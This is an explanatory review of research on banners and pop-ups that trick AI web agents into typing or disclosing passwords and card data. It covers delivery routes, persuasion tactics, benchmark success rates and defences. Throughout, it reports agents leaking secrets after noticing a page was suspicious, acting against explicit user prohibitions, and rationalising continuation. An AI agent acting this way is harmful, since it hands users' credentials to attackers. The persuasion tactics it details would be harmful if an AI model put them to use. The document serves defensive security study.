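# Credential-harvesting banners aimed at AI web agents

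## Banners that ask a browsing agent for a password

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to read web pages and to click, type and navigate for a user, for example to book a hotel or pay a bill. Much of this work requires a login, so users often give agents their credentials. A credential is a secret that proves identity to a service, such as a password, a one-time code, an API key (a string that identifies one program to another), an SSH key (a file that gives access to a remote computer) or a session token (data that identifies a browser that has already logged in). A credential-harvesting banner is a banner, overlay, pop-up or page notice that asks the agent to enter or reveal a credential for an attacker's benefit.

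A banner that asks for a password can look ordinary, because honest sites often interrupt visitors with sign-in boxes. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a measurement that found login pages on roughly 359,000 of the million most popular domains. An agent that refused every login request would avoid these banners, but it would also fail at many of the tasks people want it to do.

An attacker may be after credential entry or credential disclosure. In credential entry, the agent types or submits a credential into a form, usually one that imitates a login. In credential disclosure, the agent copies a secret it can already read into text, a file, a message or a form not made for logging in. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a set of 306 tests, includes an example of disclosure in which text on the page directs the agent to find a document with bank details on the user's computer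 and fill in a form from it. Bank details are not strictly a credential, but an SSH key could be stolen the same way. The distinction matters mostly for defence. Software can inspect a login form's password field and address before the agent submits anything. Disclosure has no equivalent place to check, because a key can leave in the middle of an ordinary email.

### The agent's loop and what the model sees

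All web agents work in roughly the same cycle. The program observes the current page, the model chooses an action, the program executes it in the browser, and the changed page becomes the next observation. This goes on until the task is complete or the agent runs out of steps. Guo and colleagues write the choice at step *t* as

$$a_t = \Pi(s_t, T, B, H_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the observation of the page, $T$ the user's task, $B$ the background information the user has supplied (often including credentials), and $H_t$ the record of earlier observations and actions. $\Pi$ is the model together with the program around it. An attacker who edits the page changes only $s_t$. If that changes the next action from "read the price table" to "click sign in", the first step of the attack has succeeded without altering the user's request. The click then becomes part of $H_t$, so the agent chooses its next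 action from a record that shows signing in already under way.

The contents of $s_t$ vary from agent to agent. Some agents read the page's code, meaning the HTML or the tree of elements (the DOM) that a browser builds from it. Many read the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the page's elements. MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains that browsers derive it from the DOM for assistive technologies such as screen readers, and that each entry carries information such as the name of a link or button. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, compares it to a web page from the nineties, with a few images and a lot of links. Other agents work from a screenshot, and many combine these sources. In *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a screenshot, the page's address and a flat list of accessibility entries, without the raw HTML. The agents tested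 in *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) get the address, the page text and the form fields, but no image.

These differences determine which banners an agent can notice. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that reads only the DOM may miss words drawn inside an image. Conversely, a fully transparent element stays in the page code although no one looking at the screen would see it. Agents that use both the code and a screenshot are more capable, but they are open to both kinds of planted content.

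Page content reaches the model in the same input as the user's request, whatever channel it comes through. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the resulting weakness indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text planted in content the agent reads as an instruction. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once a model fetches outside material. Some credential-harvesting banners are injections that directly order the agent to act. Others falsely present the page as requiring a login and leave the model to conclude that it should log in. Ahmed and colleagues focused their tests on the second kind, in which handing over the password looks like a normal step in the workflow.

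The page's origin is harder to fake than the rest of the agent's observation. Browsers use the origin, which combines protocol, hostname and port, to tell one site from another; web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* gives "https://www.example.com:443" as an example. An attacker can copy a bank's page exactly but cannot serve the copy from the bank's origin without breaking into the bank's site or its connection. The attacker can, however, register a similar-looking hostname.

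### Where the credentials lie

How much a banner can extract depends on what the agent can access. Shapira and colleagues sort agents into three types by where they run. Browser-extension agents run in the user's browser and inherit its open sessions and stored credentials. Local agents that launch a clean browser start without saved logins but can still access files on the machine. Remote agents run in an isolated environment and start without saved logins or access to the user's files, though some let the user log in and preserve the session state for later use.

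| Where the secret lies | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| The prompt, a user profile or the agent's memory | The model types or repeats a string that is already in its input |
| Passwords saved in the browser | The browser fills in a field that the attacker can read, or the agent copies the password from the browser's own settings |
| A vault (a store outside the model that releases or uses credentials under a rule) | The rule approves the wrong destination, or the secret becomes readable after its release |
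| A session already logged in | No password: the agent acts inside the account, or copies out a code or key that the account displays |
| Files on the user's computer | An agent with file access opens the right file and copies from it |

The prompt is the easiest of these places to attack, and much of the experimental evidence concerns it. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put private data in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request) of Anthropic's Computer Use agent. They also attacked MultiOn, a commercial web agent whose long-term memory could retain a card number long after the purchase that required it. What Ahmed and colleagues call a vault belongs in the same row of the table as the prompt, because in their inbox tests the agent receives all of it at the start. Their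 results therefore measure how a model treats secrets it can read, and provide little evidence about a store that hides the password from the model.

An attacker has little reason to ask for a password when the agent is already logged in. If the agent has a mailbox open, for example, the page can try to get it to send mail from that account.

### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model (the statement of what an attacker can and cannot do) assumes that the attacker controls the page's content and the destination of its forms, but not the agent, the user or the task. Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the task, the model or the system prompt and cannot observe the model's reasoning, so anyone who can register a domain and copy a web page fits the description.

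Ahmed and colleagues count a run as a leak if any of the user's account data reaches an unauthorised destination. For each service, the only authorised destination is the official hostname over valid HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection. Sending the data to the correct hostname without encryption therefore also counts as a leak.

A compromised genuine site is a worse case. *EIA* (short for "environmental injection attack"; Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) considers a site whose developers have unknowingly used a contaminated code library, or one whose own developer has turned malicious. A planted field sends whatever the agent types somewhere else, and checking the page's address does not catch this because the address bar still shows the right origin.

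Research on the subject dates back to two 2024 papers, which tested models that have long since been replaced. Liao and colleagues planted invisible form fields on copies of real pages and tested them over 177 action steps. In the most effective arrangement, the agent typed a specific piece of personal data into the planted field at up to 70% of steps. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) used visible pop-ups and reported an average attack success rate of 86%, the share of steps with a pop-up on screen at which the agent clicked it. The pop-ups led nowhere, so the figure measures clicks rather than leaked data. The default attacker also knew the user's request, and using substitutes for that knowledge cut the rate by 61% in relative terms. Later studies measured what agents did after the click. Cao and colleagues judged whether the agent had completed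 the whole malicious task, such as sending out a private file. Ahmed and colleagues counted submitted secrets and paired phishing runs with legitimate ones, so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

### How agents reach such pages

A cloned site is the simplest trap, but the attacker has to bring the agent to it. Email works well for this because agents that sort a user's inbox routinely open messages from strangers. Ahmed and colleagues placed phishing messages among unrelated mail and asked seven models only to triage the inbox. All seven leaked account data in at least some runs, though nobody had asked them to log in. They leaked less than when the user supplied a link and requested a login, but they left more of the legitimate requests undone.

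Attackers can also reach agents through advertisements. Wu and colleagues document a case from 2026 in which the top sponsored result in a Google search led, after a redirect of about a second, to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain Aldi. An agent shopping for a user would have seen the same listing. Advertising can also place the banner on a legitimate page. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes this as one of two delivery methods available to its attacker; the other is hosting the malicious site.

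Posts on forums that people trust can also lead agents to disclose data. At Columbia University, Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave card numbers and addresses to a fake shop in 10 of 10 trials when a planted Reddit post sent it there, and in 0 of 10 when they gave it the shop's link directly. They attribute the difference to the agent's trust in a known platform, but the post also contained instructions that the bare link lacked, so the comparison cannot show whether the platform or the instructions caused the difference. Card data may also be easier to extract than passwords. In *ScamWorld*, which tested six models from 2026, agents went ahead with payments more readily than with requests for credentials.

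### From task to leak: comparing train fares

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent for the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin on Friday. The model can read the user's profile, which includes the email address and password for a rail operator account. The agent searches, opens a sponsored result and lands on what appears to be the operator's fare page. An overlay covers the fare table, with instructions for visitors to sign in to see prices. It has two fields, a button and a small cross in the corner.

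The overlay hides the prices the agent needs to finish its task, and the model's input contains login details that fit the two fields. The model enters them and presses the button. The overlay closes and a list of fares appears. The agent reports the 9:14 at 41 euros, which may be correct, and the user has no reason to suspect that the operator never received the login details.

The leak could have stopped at any of these decisions:

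1. Which result to open. The operator's own address, from a bookmark or an earlier booking, would have avoided the false page altogether.
2. Whether the task needs a login. Train fares are normally public. The agent could have closed the overlay, tried another site, or told the user that it could not see the prices.
3. Whether the password belongs here. The hostname was not the operator's, and a comparison of the two would have shown it.
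4. Whether the model should have the password in the first place. Had a vault held it, the model would have had nothing to type, and the vault could have refused the unfamiliar origin.
5. Whether to ask the user, and when. A request for approval has to come before the agent types. Liao and colleagues showed that a page can send off the contents of a field without any click on a button, so a confirmation tied to the button may arrive too late.

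An agent that has given away a password can still limit the damage by telling the user that it signed in and at which address. The user would then have a chance to change the password quickly.

If the overlay instead asks for a one-time code that has just arrived in the user's open mailbox, the agent would have to copy the code from the mailbox into a plain text box. This changes the case from credential entry to credential disclosure. A vault that guards only the saved password would not protect the code, because the code was never stored there.

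## How a banner makes login look like part of the task

Before it collected anything, the overlay in the train-fare example displayed a message that visitors had to sign in to see prices. An agent that meets a bare request for a password has to decide whether to give a secret to the page, and safety training has made models somewhat wary of such requests. When a banner instead presents login as a precondition for continuing, the agent first decides whether the task now includes signing in, which is a milder question because agreeing discloses nothing yet. Once it agrees, the agent adds login to its plan and treats filling in the form that appears a step later as the next part of the task.

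The agent also has little evidence it can use to check the banner's claim that a login is required. Sites decide what visitors can see without an account, so the page is usually the best source on whether a login is necessary, but the attacker controls the content of a cloned page.

Guo and colleagues designed LoginTrap so that the agent agrees to log in before it gives up any data. The altered page first leads the agent to click the login button. Its banner does not ask for private information, because a direct request would expose the attacker's purpose too early. The credentials are in the agent's background information throughout, and they leave only when the agent copies them into the form on the next page.

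### Eighty cloned pages and a close button

Guo and colleagues' experiment used 1,175 ordinary tasks from Mind2Web, a public collection of tasks on real websites, and clones of the 80 pages those tasks belong to. Travel sites supplied the most (24 pages and 309 tasks), and the rest cover services, information, shopping and entertainment. The tasks include finding a detail on the page and comparing what it offers.

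The researchers added a pop-up to each cloned page, with a short statement, a login button and a close button, and left the rest of the page unchanged. The agent therefore always had a visible alternative to logging in. The login button led to a page the researchers controlled, which had a description written to match the cloned site and, below it, a form for sensitive information. Every run began in a fresh browser and ended after at most five steps.

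GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote each pop-up's statement from the page content, without seeing the user's task. Two more model calls then predicted whether an agent would click the login button, one with a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions. The program revised any text that failed this screening. GPT-4o also powered some of the agents tested, which may partly explain their results, though the texts worked on models from other companies too.

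Guo and colleagues report two rates for each set of runs:

- The login entry rate is the share of task runs in which the agent clicked the forged login button.
- The attack success rate is the share in which the agent clicked the button and then entered sensitive information from its background into the controlled form. Typing the data is enough, whether or not the agent submits the form.

Both rates come from logged browser actions, so a model's stated suspicions do not affect them.

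The researchers first tested four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in Browser-Use, an open-source agent program in which the model picks browser actions directly. On average, the agents clicked the login button in 93% of runs and gave up data in 86%. The researchers then kept GPT-4o and compared Browser-Use with LiteWebAgent, an academic system, and Skyvern, another open-source tool. Depending on the program, the agents clicked the login button in 84% to 94% of runs and gave up data in 68% to 89%, or 79% on average.

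With Browser-Use, all 80 pages produced at least one leak in nine attempts (three tasks, each run three times) for each of the four models. Even a page that worked only 40% of the time would produce a leak within nine independent attempts about 99% of the time, so it is more informative that the first attempt was usually enough with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why a click does not always become a leak

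Since a leak requires a click, the two rates are linked:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{login entry rate} \times P(\text{data entered} \mid \text{login clicked})$$

Once an agent had accepted that it needed to log in, it entered the data about 92% of the time (86% divided by 93%), so the outcome depended largely on that first decision.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the larger gaps between how often they clicked the banner and how often they leaked credentials. Guo and colleagues attribute these gaps to interruptions after the click. The logs include half-filled forms, runs that ended early and agents that went back to the original task. Some of those agents may have become suspicious of the form, but we can't tell from a record of their actions. The five-step limit may also have contributed, since an agent that spends a step on each field can run out of steps before it finishes the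 form. If so, the same agents would leak credentials more often with a higher limit than they did in these tests.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 carried the login through most consistently. Once they had accepted it as part of the task, they were better at completing it, though they were not necessarily easier to fool at the pop-up. Guo and colleagues see a similar pattern among the agent programs. LiteWebAgent, which had a lower attack success rate, first describes an action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page, and it can pick the wrong field at each match. Skyvern divides the work among a planner, an actor and a validator that checks progress. When the plan already includes a login, a completed login form counts as progress, so the checks meant to keep the agent on task can help the attack succeed. This is the researchers' interpretation of the logs.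 They did not, for instance, remove the validator and run Skyvern again.

If this interpretation is right, an agent that gets better at filling in forms will leak more credentials unless it also gets better at deciding which forms to fill in. Clumsiness with forms is a poor safeguard because developers are working hard to remove it.

The surrounding page also had some influence. Shopping, travel and entertainment sites often involve accounts, bookings and memberships, so a login prompt fits in easily. On service and information pages, the prompt could look less relevant to the task, but the attack still worked.

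### Conflicts with the facts and with the user's goal

LoginTrap tests one pretext in depth, while *When Bots Take the Bait*, by Wu and colleagues, compares many. The paper uses the name AgentBait for attacks that persuade an agent through a misleading situation, as a fraudster would a person, without hidden commands or software exploits.

In each AgentBait test, a web page gives the agent a reason to take a risky action, and a prompt gives it background facts and the user's goal. Combining five kinds of reason, four kinds of action, five patterns of conflict between page and prompt, and five contexts (shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email) produces 500 tasks. Wu and colleagues ran them on five open-source agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o with default settings. They counted an attack as successful when the agent's action log contained the risky action, such as typing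 the test card number into a field. Attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, ranging from 62.6% on Skyvern to 72.0% on LiteWebAgent.

Two variables describe the conflict between page and prompt. Environment consistency (α) compares the page's claims with the agent's background knowledge. It is 0 when they contradict each other, for example when the background knowledge is that the user's PayPal account is normal but the page says it is frozen. It is 1 when they don't contradict each other, even if the agent cannot confirm the claim. Intention consistency (γ) compares the requested action with the user's goal. It is −1 when the action goes against the goal, +1 when the user has authorised it, and 0 when it looks like part of the task but goes too far. For example, γ is 0 when the user asks the agent to register for a website and the page requires a bank card number.

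The table gives the average attack success rate for each pattern. Wu and colleagues leave out the sixth combination because an action that fits both the facts and the user's wishes involves no deception.

| | User ruled the action out (γ = −1) | User did not address it (γ = 0) | User allowed it (γ = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page contradicts the background (α = 0) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Page does not contradict it (α = 1) | 55.4% | 75.2% | not an attack |

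When background facts in the prompt contradicted the page, attacks succeeded only two to three percentage points less often than when they did not. The user's instructions made a much larger difference, about 20 points, but even when they explicitly prohibited an action, the agents took it in more than half of the runs. Most login banners fall in the middle column, because someone who asks for train times rarely says whether the agent may sign in. The same paper bases a defence, SUPERVISOR, on these two variables.

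Cautions built into the frameworks did not visibly help either. Agent-E's instructions warn against login requests, LiteWebAgent's tell the agent to stay within the task, and SeeAct's allow it to stop when an action looks dangerous. Yet Skyvern, for which the paper lists no built-in safeguard, had the lowest average attack success rate of the five. The frameworks differ in too many other ways for this to show that warnings are ineffective, but it does show that a general warning in the agent's instructions does not guarantee protection.

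### Which reasons persuade an agent

Averaged over the five frameworks, the kinds of reason ranked as follows:

| Kind of reason | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Context integration | The page presents the risky action as one more step of the current task | 76.0% |
| Trusted entity | The request seems to come from a bank, public body, known brand or contact | 75.8% |
| Reward | The page offers a benefit in return | 69.8% |
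| Social proof | The page claims that most other people have complied | 65.2% |
| Urgency | The page sets a deadline or threatens a loss | 62.6% |

A login banner mainly uses context integration, making the login look like part of the task, and often borrows a trusted name. The averages combine frameworks with very different results. Urgency worked in 83% of Browser Use's runs and 43% of Skyvern's, so the lower part of the ranking could easily change if other agents were tested.

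To find out why context integration works, Wu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a course registration form. They added an extra step at the end and changed only the line introducing it. With no introductory line, the attack succeeded in 55.0% of runs. A line that presented the step as part of registering for the course the user had named raised this to 78.4%. When the line referred to a different course, the rate was 48.4%. When it described the step as optional, the agent still did it in 65.0% of runs.

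The percentages for individual frameworks are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests twelve runs per framework and 60 per condition. With samples of that size, the 23-point gain from the matching line is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seven-point drop for the wrong course and the ten-point rise for the optional step could well be. Wu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that agents partly resist requests that do not fit their task, which is plausible but needs more runs. The 55% in the control condition deserves as much attention as the gain, because it shows that agents often comply with an extra field at the end of a form even without any persuasion.

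The logs from the matching condition help explain the gain. Agents often justified the step by saying they needed to complete registration for the course, repeating almost word for word the reason that the planted line gave along with its request.

To test the effect of authority, Wu and colleagues deleted words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted-entity pages and left everything else unchanged. The average success rate fell from 75.8% to 61.5%. Agent-E's rate fell most, by 30.8 points. On one task, its log referred to the need to comply with government regulations before the deletion and to not disclosing personal information after it. The researchers suggest that models trust such words because official and reference sources dominate their training data. The experiment shows that the words matter but does not test that explanation, and the 61.5% success rate without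 them must have other causes.

The position and timing of the request had smaller effects. Moving a malicious field from the beginning of a form to the end raised success by about eight percentage points, perhaps because filling in the last field looks like the natural way to finish. Pop-ups succeeded in 54.4% of runs when they appeared as the page loaded and 36.0% when they appeared after the agent had acted. Most of that difference came from one framework, Skyvern, where the success rate fell from 72% to 8%. The average for the other four frameworks fell from 50% to 43%.

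### Secrets that agents guard better

AgentBait succeeded less often when the page asked for something obviously secret. Agents granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the relevant runs, disclosed ordinary personal details such as an address in 72.0% and downloaded untrusted files in 69.9%. The rate was 56.4% for the group that includes identity numbers, bank cards and passwords. Explicit refusals accounted for 72.4% of all failed attacks, and in every framework they were most common in this group. Safety training evidently helps the models refuse open requests for secrets, though in these tests it stopped fewer than half of them.

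LoginTrap's indirect approach may get around part of that protection. Both studies ran Browser-Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern with GPT-4o, so a rough comparison is possible. The three averaged about 54% on AgentBait's requests for sensitive data and 79% on LoginTrap. Agreeing to log in first may make the later request seem routine, which would explain the gap. But the gap could also arise because some of AgentBait's tasks contained an explicit prohibition from the user, or because LoginTrap screened its texts before using them. A cleaner test would use the same form on the same pages, showing it immediately in half the runs and after a login click in the other half.

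### What the test pages leave out

The high rates come from conditions that differ from a real attack in several ways, and not all of the differences favour the attacker.

AgentBait tested all its attacks on agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and LoginTrap used the same model for its whole comparison of agent programs. LoginTrap's other models include Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several generations since, trained specifically to resist hostile web content. The percentages therefore measure how the mechanism affected those older models and are a poor estimate of how it would affect an agent installed today.

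Both studies also put the secrets in the prompt. An AgentBait prompt might give the user's identity number, add a fact about discounts and then ask for help buying a computer. A model could reasonably assume the user wanted it to use the number, since there is no other obvious reason to include it. Some of the test values were also plainly artificial, such as a number made of consecutive digits, and a model may be less careful with data that looks invented. Both features probably raise the rates.

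Guo and colleagues served their clones and login page from a local test environment, and Wu and colleagues also hosted their pages locally, so the agent had no genuine or misspelled hostname to check. It is hard to judge how this affected the results. In a real attack, a careful agent could detect that the address was wrong, but a local address might also make an agent less cautious if it concludes that it is working on a developer's test page. The two studies measure how far a page's content can persuade an agent. They provide little evidence on whether the agent would compare origins, which CredLeakBench tests more directly.

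Their attack success rates also cannot distinguish an agent that the banner deceived from one that signs in wherever a page offers a login. Better fraud recognition would help the first agent, but the second needs a rule about when a task justifies logging in.

Wu and colleagues checked whether their simplified pages had exaggerated the problem. They cloned pages from 26 real websites, added pop-ups and ran 104 tests on each framework, using the two most effective kinds of reason. The attacks succeeded in 38.5% to 87.5% of tests, depending on the framework, which was modestly lower overall than on the simplified pages. Much of the drop came from crashes, clicks on the wrong element and navigation to the wrong site. Among runs that ended in either a successful attack or a refusal, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in every framework. This supports the suspicion that more competent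 agents leak more. However, the pop-ups asked for personal details or permissions, so the tests did not cover passwords on realistic pages.

### Newer models and planted warnings

Some models from 2026 recognise a planted notice. In *ClawTrap*, Zhao and Cui (2026) altered web traffic on its way to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. In one demonstration, they asked the agent to visit Google and describe the page, and placed an urgent but false security warning over the real page. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 all flagged the warning as suspicious or foreign to the page, and suggested causes such as a browser extension or proxy interference. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, listed the page's title, language setting and elements but did not flag anything as suspicious. The project's demonstration page, *Iframe Injection*, classes that response as higher risk, although GPT-5-nano, like the other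 models, did not act on the warning.

The demonstration is encouraging because the models had to assess the warning separately from the rest of the page, which was Google's own. In another test, GPT-5.4 detected that a forged BBC homepage was not the normal one and proposed checking the BBC's news feed, while GPT-5-mini summarised the false headlines as news.

Recognising a false notice when asked to describe a page does not establish that the same model would withhold a password when the notice blocks its task. Zhao and Cui present individual responses without success rates, call the work a proof of concept and leave credential handling for later. Their task also made caution easy. The user had asked for a description of the page, so reporting an odd warning helped answer the request, and the agent could finish without getting past it. In LoginTrap, the agent has to get past the pop-up to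 continue its task.

The developers' own tests are larger and appear in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish at its release. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran browser attacks in 129 environments that it had kept out of training and selected so that the agent always saw the attack. A program checked whether the attack had worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 0%. The card also includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

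OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a similar improvement. In OpenAI's tests of instructions planted in outside content, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol figure describes attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card gives 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol because the two companies used different selections of attacks, so comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% would be misleading. OpenAI's figures also do not isolate browsing.

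Another OpenAI test, closer to ordinary use, placed Astra in realistic office and browser applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Its data exfiltration rate was 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a model that resists nearly all planted commands sometimes sent data where it should not.

A 2026 VentureBeat comparison of developers' safety documents found no published evaluation of prompt injection for Google's Gemini 3.x models.

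Attack success rates can rise a great deal with repeated attempts. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the attack must have failed in some scenarios however often it was repeated. LoginTrap's 86% is the rate for individual runs, each with one prepared banner, and doesn't reflect repeated attempts.

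Claude Sonnet 4 allows the most direct comparison between the developers' tests and the banner studies because it appears in both. In Anthropic's tests, 13.8% of browser attacks on Sonnet 4 succeeded without added safeguards, and 2.0% succeeded with improved ones. In LoginTrap, attacks on four models, including Sonnet 4, had an average success rate of 86%. Since no model's rate can exceed 100%, the rate for Sonnet 4 could not have been much below 42%. LoginTrap's banners therefore worked on Sonnet 4 at least three times as often as Anthropic's attacks did without added safeguards.

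Part of the gap may arise because LoginTrap used a different agent program and supplied the secrets in the prompt. The kind of attack probably matters too. Anthropic's card defines prompt injection as a planted instruction, but a login banner can work just by making a false statement about the site. Training a model to ignore planted instructions does not necessarily teach it to doubt such a statement. The 0% for Opus 5, though strong evidence about attacks like those in Anthropic's 129 environments, is therefore weaker evidence about false login requirements. Running LoginTrap's 1,175 tasks on Opus 5 and Astra would show how much of the improvement carries over.

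## Why agents that notice a suspicious page still submit the password

Language models are good at spotting scam sites when someone asks them to. In *ScamWorld*, Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and sent agents to them. Agents told to look around and judge whether a site was legitimate identified 97% of the scams, but agents given an ordinary errand, such as buying something or booking a rental, stopped and warned the user in only 75% of runs. In 11% to 35% of the errand runs, depending on the model, they completed the payment or other final step that the scam required. When asked directly about the sites that had deceived them, the same agents identified 95% as scams.

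Not knowing what a scam looks like explains little of this failure. Sometimes the agent never considers whether the site is genuine, because nothing in the task prompts it to. Other times it notices something wrong and continues anyway. In 45% of the deceived runs in ScamWorld, the agent named a specific risk before it took the final step.

### Ninety-one fake sites

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents carry on despite their own suspicion. Its benchmark, Scammer4U, contains 91 attacker-controlled sites and ten benign ones that ask for the same information for legitimate reasons. The sites cover 16 categories and eight kinds of attack. Each agent received a user's profile, including a payment card, a US social security number and a password, then worked inside one of the sites.

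The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025 and all among the smaller models in their families. They ran every combination of site, model and written guidance five times, about 7,500 sessions in total. A session counted as a leak if any "critical" value reached the attacker's server. Critical values include card and social security numbers as well as passwords, so the rates below do not measure how often agents leaked passwords alone.

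Before the first run, Roy and colleagues committed their analysis plan to the project's repository, including the results that would count against their two main claims, so that they couldn't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the data. They also checked whether the low rates merely reflected agents getting lost, and found that about 87% of sessions reached the attacker's form. Sixteen human reviewers, shown a mix of the synthetic sites and captures of real phishing pages, told them apart 47.5% of the time, about as well as guessing.

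The leak rate on the benign sites was zero. Roy and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks caused the leaks and that the agents do not fill in every form. But the leak rate counts only data that reaches an attacker, so it does not show whether the agents completed the honest forms, which a user would want to know. The benign sites also appear to have been a small part of the study. The 91 attacker sites account for 7,280 sessions, which leaves enough sessions to test the ten benign sites under one guidance condition but not under all four. If so, the study cannot show whether guidance made the agents refuse honest requests.

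### A reminder, a checklist and a pause

The four conditions call for increasing caution. The first gives the agent no privacy guidance. The second adds a one-line privacy reminder, and the third adds a checklist of phishing signs. The fourth requires the agent to stop before any submission and ask itself whether the site is safe. The table gives the share of sessions that leaked critical data.

| Guidance | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
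|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% | 62.4% |
| Checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 51.9% |
| Reflection before submitting | 24.0% | 36.1% | 77.4% | 60.7% | 49.4% |

Guidance helped three of the models a lot but barely helped Llama 4 Scout. The checklist cut Haiku's leaks by about two thirds. Reflection did slightly worse than the checklist for Haiku and slightly better for the others, but each figure comes from 455 sessions, so differences of a few points may be chance. Going from no guidance to a checklist clearly mattered more than going from a checklist to reflection.

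The first registered claim was that guidance alone is not enough. Roy and colleagues had agreed to abandon it if any condition lowered the combined rate by 30 points or more, and the largest drop was 23.3. That result depends partly on which models they included. Without Llama 4 Scout, the average for the other three falls by about 29 points, close to the threshold. The remaining leaks support the claim better than the missed threshold does. Even Haiku with a checklist handed over critical data in nearly one in five sessions, and few users would accept that from an agent that holds their card number.

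### What the 30-point gap measures

A separate language model read each agent's reasoning and judged whether it had flagged the site as suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that agents still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions where they had flagged the site, compared with 66.1% of sessions where they had not. The researchers call this 30.2-point difference the detection–action gap.

The name is a little misleading, because a larger gap would be better. If every suspicious agent stopped, their submission rate would be zero and the gap would be 66 points. Instead, they submitted the password 35.9% of the time in the reflection condition, where agents were told to pause and think. The researchers had said in advance that a rate of 10% or less would refute their claim that recognition does not reliably stop submission, and the observed rate was far higher.

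The 30.2-point gap does not measure the effect of becoming suspicious. The agents that flagged a site were probably facing more obvious scams on average, or running on more careful models, and either could have reduced leaks regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning. The gap appears in all four model families, so differences between models cannot fully explain it, but the sites could still differ in how obvious the scams were.

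In the transcripts, some agents justified continuing by saying they had done their due diligence. Others reasoned that the page looked like a real bank login, or accepted the form's own claim that it was secure. One Llama 4 Scout agent submitted a social security number, a card number and its security code, then ended the task by writing "I strongly suspect that this website is a scam". Roy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in such cases accompanies the action but does not control it.

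ScamWorld's transcripts suggest a less drastic explanation. About nine in ten of the deceived agents that expressed a concern gave the user's request as their reason for proceeding. Some treated a spending limit as approval of a fee the user had never heard of. Agents that stopped often argued that the request did not cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. In these cases the reasoning may well affect the action, but the agent draws the wrong conclusion about what the user has authorised. Wu and colleagues caution that these are the agents' own explanations and may not be the real causes.

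An agent might also submit the password because it believes it is in a test where nothing real is at stake. In 70% of its ScamWorld runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was being evaluated. However, excluding all runs in which an agent mentioned an evaluation changed each model's rates by at most eight points, and telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the overall deception rate by only one point.

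### Passwords and payments

ScamWorld also contains the best evidence against applying the Scammer4U figures to passwords on current models. Its agents completed 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. After voicing a concern, agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs and in 3 of 360 runs involving credentials, card details or wallets. No agent submitted a password, code or recovery phrase that the user's own instructions had supplied.

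In those tests, then, suspicion and withholding credentials went together almost perfectly. The choice of models explains at least part of the difference from Scammer4U, since ScamWorld used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, later models from two of the same families. Wu and colleagues also placed a visible warning sign before every final step, which is more help than a careful attacker would give. Scammer4U counted card numbers and passwords together, and its profile looked like information the agent was meant to enter in forms. Separating these explanations would require running the newer models on Scammer4U's sites. Until then, the 35.9% is best read as a result about small models from 2025 and sensitive data in general.

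### Urgency, visibility and other design choices

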